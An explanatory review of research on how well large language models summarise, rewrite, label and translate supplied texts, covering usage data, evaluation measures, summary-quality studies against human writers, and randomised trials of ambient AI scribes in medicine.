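# Where large language models add value: summarising, rewriting, text analysis and translation

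## The four tasks and how gains in them are measured

A large language model, or model for short, is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to instructions. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all run on such models. In much of their use at work, people give them an existing text and ask them to summarise, rewrite, label or translate it.

Summarising shortens a text while keeping what matters. For example, a manager might paste in the transcript of an hour-long meeting and ask for the decisions on half a page. Rewriting keeps the content but changes the wording, tone, length or reading level, as when a clerk asks for a politer version of a curt email. In text analysis, the model sorts texts, labels them or extracts items from them. A city council might ask which of 1,000 comments on a bus plan complain about delays. Translation converts a text from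 one language to another, such as a product manual from Polish to German.

In all four tasks the user supplies the source text, so a reader can check the output against it. If a meeting summary gives the budget as €40,000, the reader can look for that figure in the transcript. Researchers call an output faithful if the source text supports everything in it, and anything important it leaves out is an omission. Omissions are harder to find than unsupported claims. A reader can often check a claim by searching the source text, but finding a missing point means reading the text, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

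Asking a model for facts is different. If someone asks when a bridge opened, the model answers from its training or from web pages it has retrieved, and the person has to find a trustworthy source to check the answer. Even users who have the source text may be unable or unwilling to check the output. Someone who reads no Turkish cannot judge a translation of a Turkish letter, and few people will reread 1,000 comments to see whether a model labelled them correctly. Checking time, the time a person spends comparing output with source text, must be subtracted from the time the model saved.

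### How common the tasks are

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorted a sample of messages from ChatGPT's consumer accounts by topic and purpose. Several of the economists work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and gave them access to the data. A model labelled the messages so that no person read them, and the team checked its work against human labels. Writing made up about 40% of work-related messages in July 2025, compared with 24% for practical guidance, according to passages of the paper reproduced in a blog post, *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025). Among users in management and business, the share for writing was 52%. National Review, citing the paper's summary, reported that in about two thirds of all writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied.

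That last figure is probably a little high. Editing or critiquing supplied text made up 10.6% of all messages in the study and translation 4.5%, against 28.1% for writing as a whole, so those two account for about 54% of writing. The rest of the two thirds appears to come from a category for arguments and summaries. OpenAI's published definition of that category covers topics "not provided in detail by the user", and one of the examples is a bare request to summarise the Book of Matthew, which the model would have to answer from memory. Even by the lower figure, more than half of the writing requests started from an existing text. David Deming, one of the economists, gave typical cases in Harvard Gazette's *The fear*: summarising documents, cutting 1,000 words down to 800, and translating a text into Farsi.

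Data from 2026 show the same pattern. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 175,274 prompts sent to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an office assistant, during one week of February 2026. Almost a quarter were requests to edit text. Summarising, planning and meeting-related requests together made up only about 7%, but the sample excludes requests made directly inside the applications, such as summarising an email thread in Outlook, so it must understate summarising by an unknown amount. In earlier data from the same product, the broader category of refining content rose from under 22% of requests to 28.5% between June and September 2025.

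Creating written and visual materials was still the most common work use of consumer ChatGPT accounts in the first quarter of 2026, though its share was falling, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). In OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, writing remains more common in work messages than in private ones. Both releases exclude company accounts, so they probably understate business use.

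OpenAI's scheme has no separate category for sorting and labelling text. Chat samples would contain little of it anyway, because an analyst with 50,000 survey answers will usually send them to a model through a program rather than a chat window.

### Ratings, trials and workplace records

The evidence on how well models do these tasks comes in three main forms, and each answers a different question.

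In a blind quality rating, judges read texts by a model and by people without knowing which is which, and score them or pick the better one. This is cheap and removes any prejudice for or against machine writing. But the judges see only finished texts, so they don't learn how long a person would need to correct the model's errors. A judge who hasn't read the source text closely may also favour a fluent summary that gets a drug dosage wrong.

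A randomised trial assigns people by chance to do a task with or without a model, then compares how long they take and how good their work is. Random assignment should make the groups alike in skill and motivation, so a difference larger than chance would produce is the model's effect. Trials are less realistic than everyday work, because the tasks tend to be short, participants may know little about the subject, and nobody checks afterwards whether a colleague had to redo the text. They are also scarce, at least in medicine. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found 84 randomised trials among 11,628 records, or 0.7%.

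Workplace records cover real work over months, with measures such as minutes spent in the software, documents finished and corrections entered. However, staff usually choose whether to use the tool, and if those who take it up were already faster, the records will show a gain that the tool did not cause. Comparing each person before and after adoption helps, unless the workload changed in the same month. An employer can avoid this problem by assigning access by lottery, which makes the rollout a randomised trial. Even then, a log of drafting time leaves out the time other people spend on corrections.

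Every claim that a model is better or worse than people also depends on the human baseline, meaning the human performance it is compared with, and a different baseline can reverse the result. Suppose judges score summaries out of ten and the model averages 7. Crowd workers paid per summary average 6, specialists with a free afternoon average 8, and the same specialists with ten minutes at the end of a shift average 6.5. The model does better than the crowd workers and the rushed specialists, but worse than the specialists who have time. The baseline that matters to an employer is whoever would otherwise do the work. Sometimes nobody would, as with the many meetings for which no one writes minutes, and the alternative to a mediocre summary is then no summary.

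Human references cause a related problem. Researchers often score a model's summary or translation by how closely it resembles one written by a person, called a reference. If the reference is poor, a better summary or translation can score lower because it resembles the reference less.

### Precision, recall and agreement

Labelling can be scored more strictly, because each label is right or wrong against an agreed answer. For example, expert coders decide that 100 of the 1,000 comments on the bus plan complain about delays. The model marks 120 comments as delay complaints and is right about 80 of them.

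| | Experts: complaint | Experts: no complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: complaint | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Model: no complaint | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of the truly relevant items that the model finds: 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of the items it marks that truly are relevant, 80 of 120, or 67%. Specificity is the share of the irrelevant items that it correctly rejects, 860 of 900, or about 96%. The F1 score combines precision and recall in a single number between 0 and 1, their harmonic mean:

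F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a model cannot get a high F1 by marking every comment as a complaint, which would give perfect recall but very low precision. Accuracy is less useful. The model labels 940 of the 1,000 comments correctly, or 94%, but a model that never marked a complaint would reach 90%.

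Precision also depends on how common the relevant items are. Suppose the same model, with the same recall and specificity, processes another 1,000 comments, of which only ten are complaints. It finds 8 complaints and wrongly marks 44 other comments, so precision drops to 15%. A precision figure from one collection of texts therefore does not carry over to another. Which figure matters most depends on which error does more harm. For example, a researcher who screens studies for a medical review will accept many false alarms to avoid missing a trial.

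All of this treats the experts' labels as the truth, but experts disagree. To measure how much, researchers have two or more coders independently label the same texts using the same codebook, a set of written rules for assigning labels. Coders often agree by chance when one label is much more common than the others, so many studies correct for this. A common corrected measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be calculated from the same table by treating the model and the experts as two coders. They disagree on 60 of 1,000 comments, or 6%. "Complaint" makes up 220 of their 2,000 labels, or 11%, so two labels drawn at random would differ about 19.6% of the time (2 × 0.11 × 0.89). Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.06/0.196, or about 0.69.

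An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly require at least 0.8 but accept values down to about 0.67 for tentative conclusions. A model's alpha should also be compared with the alpha between trained people using the same codebook. If two people reach only 0.70, a model at 0.69 is doing about as well as another person would, and the codebook, rather than the model, may need work.

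Trials of writing often report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If graders mark reports from 1 to 7 and the marks of people working without a model have a standard deviation of one point, an average gain of 0.4 points is an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. If the marks follow a bell curve, that gain would lift an average writer above roughly 66% of the unaided group. Using standard deviations allows comparison between studies with different scales, but the size of the effect also depends on who takes part. If the writers were more alike and their marks had a standard deviation of only half a point, the same 0.4-point gain would be an effect of 0.8 standard deviations.

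### Studies of older models

Developers replace models faster than researchers can publish tests of them. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) calculated the age of the newest model tested in each of 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026, many of them medical. The median age at publication was 474 days overall and 531 days for 2026. A November 2026 paper with a 531-day lag tested a model from about June 2025. Among the 2026 publications for which a successor model could be identified, 97% came out after the successor's release.

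Peer review accounts for less of the delay than the time before submission. In journal articles with a known submission date, the median model was 299 days old at submission, and the median wait from submission to publication was 137 days. Preprints, which authors post without waiting for review, had a median lag of 218 days.

Randomised trials are further behind. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that in medicine the median trial tested a model 21 months old, while the median preprint tested one 3 months old. In their data, the use of discontinued model families explains this gap better than the time trials take. 62% of the trials tested a family that its developer had discontinued, and among studies of families still under development, trials tested models no older than those in other studies. Only 22 trials were in that second group, so the comparison may have missed some effect of slow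 timelines. Half of the trials that named a model gave no version, access date or similar detail to identify the exact system.

Tested models trail the best available ones partly because they are older, but also because researchers often test a cheaper version of a model when a stronger one is on sale. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the tested models with the most capable one available at the time, using an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by roughly 4 points a year. Among the 746 papers that stated when they ran their tests, however, the median gap was only 3.5 points. Either researchers who state their test dates also test better models, or estimating the missing dates inflated the larger figure. Only 18.4%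 of the full texts gave a test date, and about half of the abstracts contained conclusions about "AI" in general.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so they warn that a study is not wrong just because it tested an older model: "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". If a model from 2024 matched trained assistants at a labelling task, a current one probably does too, but newer models are not necessarily better at every task, so it is safer to test one on a sample of one's own texts. If the 2024 model failed, that is weak evidence about the models people use now.

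Time savings measured with one model are harder to apply to later models, because they also depend on people. A better model makes fewer errors, but staff may still need to read the whole source text to check its output, and they may check less carefully once errors become rare. Results also depend on the exact version of the model, its price tier, and whether it ran in a reasoning mode, in which it works through intermediate steps before answering. If a recent journal article gives no version or test date, a reasonable first guess is that it tested a model released about a year and a half before publication.

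## Summarising documents: quality against human-written summaries

A good procedure makes a summary quicker to check. The following steps suit a report, an article or a set of minutes.

1. State who will read the summary and why. A finance director deciding on a budget and a new colleague catching up need different summaries of the same report.
2. Set a length in words and count the result. *Not too long do read* (2025) reports extreme variation in the length of very short model-written summaries of research papers.
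3. Supply the whole text, not just its title or a link. If it is too long for the model, split it at chapter or section breaks, get a summary of each part, and combine them afterwards.
4. Ask for a pointer after each statement, such as a page or paragraph number.
5. Open each of those passages and compare it with the statement, including figures, names, dates and cautious words such as "may". A pointer can lead to a passage on the right subject that doesn't support the claim.
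6. Look for omissions separately. Skim the parts of the source text that no pointer leads to, and ask whether anything there would change the reader's mind.

Suppose a managing director must decide whether to introduce a four-day week, and an assistant gives a model this memo with numbered sentences:

> (1) From March to May, 40 employees in the Leeds office worked a four-day week on full pay. (2) They took 48 sick days, compared with 61 in the same months last year. (3) The average wait for a reply to customers rose from five hours to nine. (4) The staff council wants a second trial at a larger office before the company decides.

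The model returns:

> A four-day week cuts sick leave by about a fifth (2). The staff council wants a second trial at a larger office before any decision (4).

The figure is right, since 48 is 21% below 61. But "cuts sick leave" overstates the result. Sentence 2 reports what happened to 40 people over three months, and a mild spring could have had the same effect. The summary has no pointer to sentence 1 or 3, and it leaves out the trial details in sentence 1 and the fact in sentence 3 that customers waited almost twice as long. A corrected version might read: "In a three-month trial with 40 Leeds staff, sick days were about a fifth lower than a year earlier, but customers waited nine hours for a reply instead of five. The staff council wants a second trial at a larger office before any decision."

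### Unfaithful statements and omissions

These two kinds of error are largely independent. If the model had returned only its second sentence, the summary would have been completely faithful but of little use to the director.

Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, measured both the faithfulness and the coverage of summaries. They gave models ten news articles about the same event and asked for a summary of the points on which the articles differed. Human judges found about 96% of the sentences in GPT-4's summaries faithful, but the summaries covered only 37% of the differing answers the researchers had listed. GPT-3.5 scored 98% and 36%. The models usually drew on the first and last articles and often overlooked those in the middle. These are old models and the task was hard, but the results show that a summary can be faithful to its sources and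 still omit most of what the reader asked for.

Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. Neither invented or distorted anything in 75 answers, but both left things out. Different models tended to omit the same information. Two smaller models also made a few misreadings, but never the same ones. Comparing two models' summaries may therefore expose misreadings, but it is a poor way to find omissions.

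Using a model to do the checking has limits too. *Sci2Pol* (2025) tested leading models on policy briefs based on scientific papers and found that they accepted too many claims that merely sounded plausible. A model's check can supplement a person's, but shouldn't replace it where errors have serious consequences.

### The early news studies

Before general-purpose models, researchers usually trained a separate model for each kind of summary. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) found that people overwhelmingly preferred GPT-3's news summaries to those of the specially trained models, even though GPT-3 had received only a short instruction.

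*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024) compared model summaries with human-written ones. It first showed that the usual human references were poor. One collection used bullet points from the CNN and Daily Mail websites. Another used the opening sentence of each BBC article as the summary and removed it from the article, so facts that appeared only in that sentence had no support in the remaining text. Raters judged just 37% of the BBC references faithful to the article, against 97% of the summaries by Instruct Davinci, an early OpenAI model.

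The team therefore hired six freelance writers to summarise 100 articles in about 50 words each, at $4 for an estimated 12 to 15 minutes of work. The model overshot every word limit, so the researchers asked it for 25 words to get 50. Six raters then compared the summaries without knowing who had written them, and overall they preferred the freelancers and the model equally often. However, the raters hardly agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07, close to chance), because some consistently favoured the model and others the writers. The model copied stretches of about 12 words from the article on average, compared with about 2 for the freelancers.

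In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarise single news articles, groups of news articles, dialogues and computer code, and write summaries in a different language from the source text. Each task used 50 texts, and two graduate students compared the summaries in pairs. The students preferred the models' summaries to the human-written references in every task, and the researchers concluded that most conventional research on summarising was no longer necessary.

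That conclusion rested partly on weak reference summaries. For groups of news articles, annotators counted 62 unsupported sentences in the human summaries and 5 in GPT-4's, but 73% of those in the human summaries involved information from outside the source text, which may well have been true. The team had also built its news collections using the same methods as the older ones, so the human summaries were again mostly text that websites had published for other purposes. The study shows that models beat such summaries in 2023, but not that they would beat a careful person's.

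### Summarization is Not Dead Yet

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, found the opposite with much stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Kimi-K2.5. They ran the models between March and mid-May 2026 on texts from five datasets, chosen to be harder and more varied than news articles.

For each of 1,820 texts, three raters saw the source text and six summaries in random order, one written by a human and five by models. The raters didn't know that a human had written any of them. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness (whether it captures the key points), faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six by overall quality. They ranked the human summary above each model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' on informativeness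 and faithfulness. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than humans on coherence, which covers organisation and readability.

The five models also judged the summaries. Excluding each model's judgments of its own summaries, they chose the human summaries even more often, in 70% to 95% of comparisons. The human summaries were also shorter relative to the source text, so greater length does not explain why they were judged more informative.

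The human references came from very different sources, so the team commissioned new summaries as a check. They recruited 81 online workers, gave them the same instructions as the models, banned AI tools and allowed up to two hours per text. For 24 texts per dataset, the table shows the human lead over the five-model average in points on the five-point scale, first for the original references and then for the new summaries.

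| Dataset | Source text | Original human reference | Lead on informativeness | Lead on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | Long extracts from Chinese web novels | Synopses that people compiled from model-written chapter notes | 0.40, then 0.45 | 0.34, then 0.38 |
| SciNews | Research papers | News articles for general readers | 0.34, then 0.43 | 0.37, then 0.45 |
| DiverseSumm | Ten news articles on one event | Questions and answers from GPT-3.5, which people checked | 0.38, then 0.44 | 0.32, then 0.38 |
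| VISTA | Recorded scientific talks | Abstracts of the papers | 0.35, then 0.39 | 0.29, then 0.32 |
| EurLexSum | EU legal acts in 24 languages | Official summaries | 0.45, then 0.51 | 0.38, then 0.44 |

Two of the five original references were not written purely by humans. For *CNNSum*, Wei, Yan and colleagues (2024) had commercial models write a synopsis of each chapter. Annotators then chose the main events, corrected conflicts and rewrote the result in their own words. The references in Huang and colleagues' DiverseSumm dataset are lists of questions and answers. Liu and colleagues describe it as a dataset of coherent summaries but do not explain how they obtained prose from those lists.

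With the new summaries, the human lead grew on every dataset, which largely answers this objection. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had already seen some of the original references in training, which would have narrowed the gap. But the new writers, unlike the original ones, also had the same detailed instructions as the models, and this could explain the wider lead equally well. The result for novels is less certain than the others because, according to the instructions, a text may exceed 100,000 Chinese characters, and two hours is hardly enough to read that much carefully.

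The raters were better prepared than in the earlier studies. Of 787 applicants, 167 passed a test that required their scores to correlate with an expert's, and the team later excluded raters whose scores drifted from the others'. Agreement between raters (alpha) was at least 0.70 for every quality and dataset. This screening keeps out careless raters, but it also removes people whose taste differs from that of the one expert per dataset, so ordinary readers would probably agree less.

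### Facts from outside the source text

Raters in this study could count a statement as faithful if the source text did not contain it but a credible reference work confirmed it. This definition is looser than usual and could favour human writers, who more often add background. To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 split the summaries into single claims and check them twice, once against the source text and the web, and once against the source text alone.

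When summaries were checked against the web as well as the source text, human summaries scored higher than model summaries on average across all four checking methods. When only the source text was used, human summaries scored higher on four of the five datasets. For EU legal acts, human summaries scored 0.85 and model summaries scored 0.78 to 0.80. Even the official legal summaries scored well below 1, so these scores should not be read as error rates.

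The models outscored the human references only on research papers, with scores of 0.72 to 0.75 against 0.69. Those references are news articles, and a journalist explaining a discovery will add things that the paper doesn't mention. The additions help a reader who wants background, but they are a fault for a lawyer who needs to know what one document says, and the models did better on this task by that stricter standard. The rule on outside facts therefore explains little of the human lead in the other four datasets.

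The team also had each model write an abstract of their own unpublished paper, and found one or two errors in every abstract. Claude Opus 4.6 counted eight linguistic measures where the paper has seven, and gave the wrong name for the measure of agreement. GPT-5.4 named the wrong model as closest to the human summaries. One document is too few to estimate an error rate. Such mistakes are hard to notice in fluent prose, but readers can find them easily if the summary cites the relevant passages in the source.

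### Why the newer study disagrees with the older ones

Liu and colleagues attribute the older results partly to asking raters which summary they preferred overall, so that a fluent style could outweigh thin content. This can't be the whole explanation, because their own win rates also come from rankings of overall quality. However, their raters scored content separately before ranking, which may have made them pay more attention to it.

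The difficulty of the texts probably matters more. A news article usually puts its main points near the top, so copying a few sentences can produce a decent 50-word summary. That doesn't work for a novel or a regulation. Among the research papers, the model judges gave human summaries a lead of 0.18 points on informativeness for the shortest third and 0.54 for the longest. The lead on faithfulness grew from 0.26 to 0.57.

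The new human writers in the 2026 study also had more time, up to two hours compared with the roughly 15 minutes of work that Zhang and colleagues paid for. Neither study tested an employee who has ten minutes for a 40-page report. The 2026 results support the claim that a careful person with time still writes a more complete and more accurate summary than the models of that spring, but they don't show that a hurried person would. For a short news article, a current model is very likely good enough.

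Better instructions narrowed the gap a little. On a separate set of 120 texts, human summaries beat the models on informativeness in 75% of comparisons when the models had only a one-sentence instruction, and in 71% when they had detailed guidance. When the models first had to list the three to five most important claims with their evidence, the figure fell to 66%. When they reviewed and corrected their own drafts, the human win rate on faithfulness fell from 68% to 64%. These changes are small and come from a small sample, but asking for the main claims first adds only a sentence to the prompt.

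### Conclusions broader than the research

Overstatement, as in the four-day-week example, is common in summaries of research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined it in 4,900 summaries by ten models released between 2023 and early 2025. The models summarised 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

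They counted a summary as an overgeneralisation if it contained any of three kinds of conclusion that the original did not. The first extends a result about particular people to a whole category, as when "participants who received the drug improved" becomes "the drug helps patients". The second changes a result from the past tense to the present, and the third turns a finding into a recommendation.

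A summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B, for example, called the diabetes drug dulaglutide an "effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes. The original reported only that the drug, at either of two once-weekly doses, worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. The summary omits the doses and the duration, and adds a claim about safety.

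The rates differed widely between models given a plain request to summarise medical abstracts. The researchers also tried a prompt with the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies".

| Model, tested in March 2025 | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | not tested |
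| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies backfired for most of them. Across all the abstracts, the request nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, and nobody knows why. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to zero reduced the odds by 76%, but many chat applications don't offer this setting.

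Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three models' summaries of the full articles with summaries by medical experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles in this respect, so careful people can avoid overgeneralising. Press officers, who have reasons to promote a finding, might do worse than these experts.

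These rates count overgeneralisations, which are not necessarily false statements. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as one, though many scientists would write "is associated" themselves, and more than half of the original abstracts already contained a broad conclusion. The researchers did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader wording. The change can matter a great deal to a doctor choosing a treatment, but it often won't matter to someone who wants the gist of a paper.

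The tested models are also at least 20 months old, and only a repeat of the test would show how common the fault is in current ones. In 2025, most of the newer models did worse than the older ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and models interpret such general statements. It warns that chatbots may summarise findings more broadly than the scientists behind them would accept, but it did not repeat the summary test. Until that is done, it is safer to ask for specific things, such as the past tense, the number and kind of participants and the duration, than for accuracy in general. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend the past tense, although they did not test whether asking for it works.

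### Very long documents

Current models can process a whole book, but their summaries may not use all of it. Wei and colleagues measured the effect of length using extracts from novels, which ranged from about 16,000 to 128,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). The overlap between model summaries and human-written ones fell by 24% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and by 32% for Moonshot-v1, the best model in the test, from the shortest extracts to the longest. GPT-4o, which did worst among the large commercial models, tended to comment on the story instead of telling it.

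Part of that fall may come from the measure, because a longer text gives a 600-word summary more events to choose from, so two good summaries of a long novel will overlap less than two good summaries of a chapter. The models also date from 2024. The 2026 study's results on research papers are better evidence that length still causes trouble, because there the judges scored the content itself.

Splitting the text reduces the risk that the model skips the middle, and it makes each partial summary easier to check because its source text is short. *LongNovel* (2026), a dataset for detecting errors in summaries of novels, also relied on splitting: one human annotator summarised a chapter-sized unit, and two others revised the draft. However, a point that emerges only from several parts together, such as a contradiction between a contract's main text and its annex, may appear in none of the partial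 summaries.

A person can combine model-written notes into a summary. Annotators made the reference summaries for the Chinese novels this way, by selecting, correcting and merging chapter notes written by models. Raters in 2026 still preferred these references to summaries that five much newer models wrote alone. This is only indirect evidence for the method, since nobody compared it with its alternatives or timed it.

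Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, found a similar advantage for combined work on short texts. They showed 69 people, most with doctoral-level education, abstracts of machine-learning papers. Each abstract was written by the paper's authors, written by a small model (Llama 3.1 8B), or written by the authors and then edited by the model. The edited abstracts got the best ratings and the fully model-written ones the worst. Readers who had to guess the source were confident they could tell, but they could not do so reliably. Readers rated clarity and trustworthiness without checking claims against the papers, so the study does not measure the abstracts' accuracy.

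### Assistants that find their own sources

A much-quoted October 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found significant problems in 45% of news assistants' answers and sourcing problems in 31% (cited in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The assistants had to find their own sources before summarising them, so an answer could go wrong because the assistant had picked an outdated article or credited a statement to the wrong outlet. The 45% figure therefore does not measure how often assistants make errors when summarising a text that the user supplies.

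## Summarising medical conversations and records

Doctors write summaries as part of their job, and hospital software records how long they take. Researchers have therefore been able to compare summaries by models and professionals in blinded studies, and to run randomised trials of summarising at work. Most of the comparisons with physicians use discharge summaries, which condense the notes from a hospital stay for the next doctor. The trials test ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note.

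### Discharge summaries

Van Veen and colleagues (2024) found that model-written summaries of radiology reports, patient questions, progress notes and doctor–patient dialogues were as good as or better than those written by medical experts. A discharge summary is harder because the writer has to combine notes that several people made over several days.

In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, Williams and colleagues (2025) compared discharge summaries for 100 stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the narrative part of each summary from the patient's notes. Twenty-two physicians then rated the model's version and the original physician's without knowing which was which.

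| Average per summary | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Comprehensiveness (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Concision (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Errors of all kinds | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Invented statements | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Potential for harm (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The small difference in overall quality and the difference in invented statements could both easily be due to chance. The reviewers checked everything against the notes, so the physicians' "inventions" may include true facts that the physicians remembered but nobody had written down.

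The model left out twice as much as the physicians did. Its individual errors were about as harmful as theirs, but it made more of them, so reviewers judged its summaries riskier overall. Both average harm scores were still below 1, the level for mild, passing distress or discomfort. The reviewers thought six of the model's errors and five of the physicians' could cause permanent harm, and ten of those eleven were omissions.

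A Dutch academic hospital got a similar result in April 2025 with a tool built into its records system. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, blinded clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries. The model's summaries were more concise, less complete and about equally correct, and the total scores did not differ. However, both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the model's, and they rejected nine of the model's outright. Similar average scores can therefore hide a few summaries that a doctor wouldn't want to use.

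Unlike these ratings, the scribe trials include the time spent on corrections, because the clinicians had to correct the drafts themselves.

### From recording to signed note

An ambient scribe produces a note in five steps.

1. The clinician asks the patient for permission and starts recording, often with a phone. In the Los Angeles trial described below, fewer than 10% of patients declined.
2. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript and marks who said what.
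3. A model condenses the transcript into the usual sections of a note, such as the patient's history, the examination, test results, and the assessment and plan. Tan (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, describes a Singapore hospital's own tool, in which GPT-4o does this even when speakers mix languages.
4. The draft appears in the electronic health record. The clinician corrects it and adds what nobody said aloud, such as the look of a rash.
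5. The clinician signs the note, which then becomes part of the patient's record.

For example, a patient might say, "I stopped the blood pressure pills two weeks ago because they made me dizzy." A good draft records that the patient stopped the drug and why. If the draft mentions the dizziness but still lists the drug as current, the next doctor could raise the dose of a drug the patient no longer takes.

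### The randomised trials

*NEJM AI* published two randomised trials of AI scribes in 2025. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025), the larger of the two, assigned 238 physicians from 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, its competitor Nabla, or their usual way of working. The trial ran from November 2024 to January 2025. Logged time per note fell by 9.5% relative to the control group with Nabla (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). It fell by 1.7% with DAX, which could be due to chance.

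The absolute gain was small. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the average time per note fell by 41 seconds in the Nabla group (from 4 minutes 30 seconds) and by 18 seconds in the control group, a difference of 23 seconds. That average covers all notes, although physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, it was roughly 78 seconds per visit.

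The second trial, at the University of Wisconsin, gave Abridge, another scribe, to 66 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Researchers randomly assigned them to start in week 1, 7 or 13, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Clinicians using the scribe spent about 22 minutes less a day on notes, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Work outside working hours fell by half an hour a day. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, report that when they removed extreme values from the logs, the saving on notes remained, but the after-hours saving shrank to 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant.

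*New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, the press release from the hospital system UW Health, gives the reduction in documentation time as 30 minutes a day, which matches the less reliable after-hours figure, not the figure for notes.

The Wisconsin saving is much larger than UCLA's, which would come to about six minutes a day for a physician who writes 15 notes. One likely reason is that the Wisconsin clinicians had to be willing to use the scribe, and their median use was 71%. The products also differed, and Afshar and Baumann warn that vendors can change them during a trial without notice.

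Clinicians were under less strain in both trials. At UCLA, task load on a 400-point scale fell by 40 points with DAX and 32 with Nabla, though the Nabla result narrowly missed statistical significance. A score for well-being at work, which runs from 10 to 50, rose by nearly three points with either product. In Wisconsin, a combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, and the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion dropped from 56% to 35%. Professional fulfilment did not improve significantly.

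There is little later randomised evidence. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, a review, cites one more trial, in which clinicians tried two scribes in turn, had less burnout and spent less time on notes. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pooled the results on documentation time and rated their certainty as low. The range included no time saving.

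### Logged, observed and self-reported time

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of logged time, but it was not randomised. It compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five US academic health systems. Those with a scribe spent 16 minutes less (about 10%) on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care. Their logged work outside scheduled hours fell by 3 minutes, which could be due to chance. At four of the five sites clinicians chose whether to take part, so self-selection may explain some of the difference.

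Logs can overstate the time spent on notes, since a note can stay open while the doctor does something else. Trained observers in Singapore therefore timed nine clinicians during 169 consultations, some with the scribe and some without. Tan reports that documentation took 4.5 minutes with the scribe and 5.3 without. Total time per patient barely changed, at 13.2 minutes with the scribe and 13.7 without.

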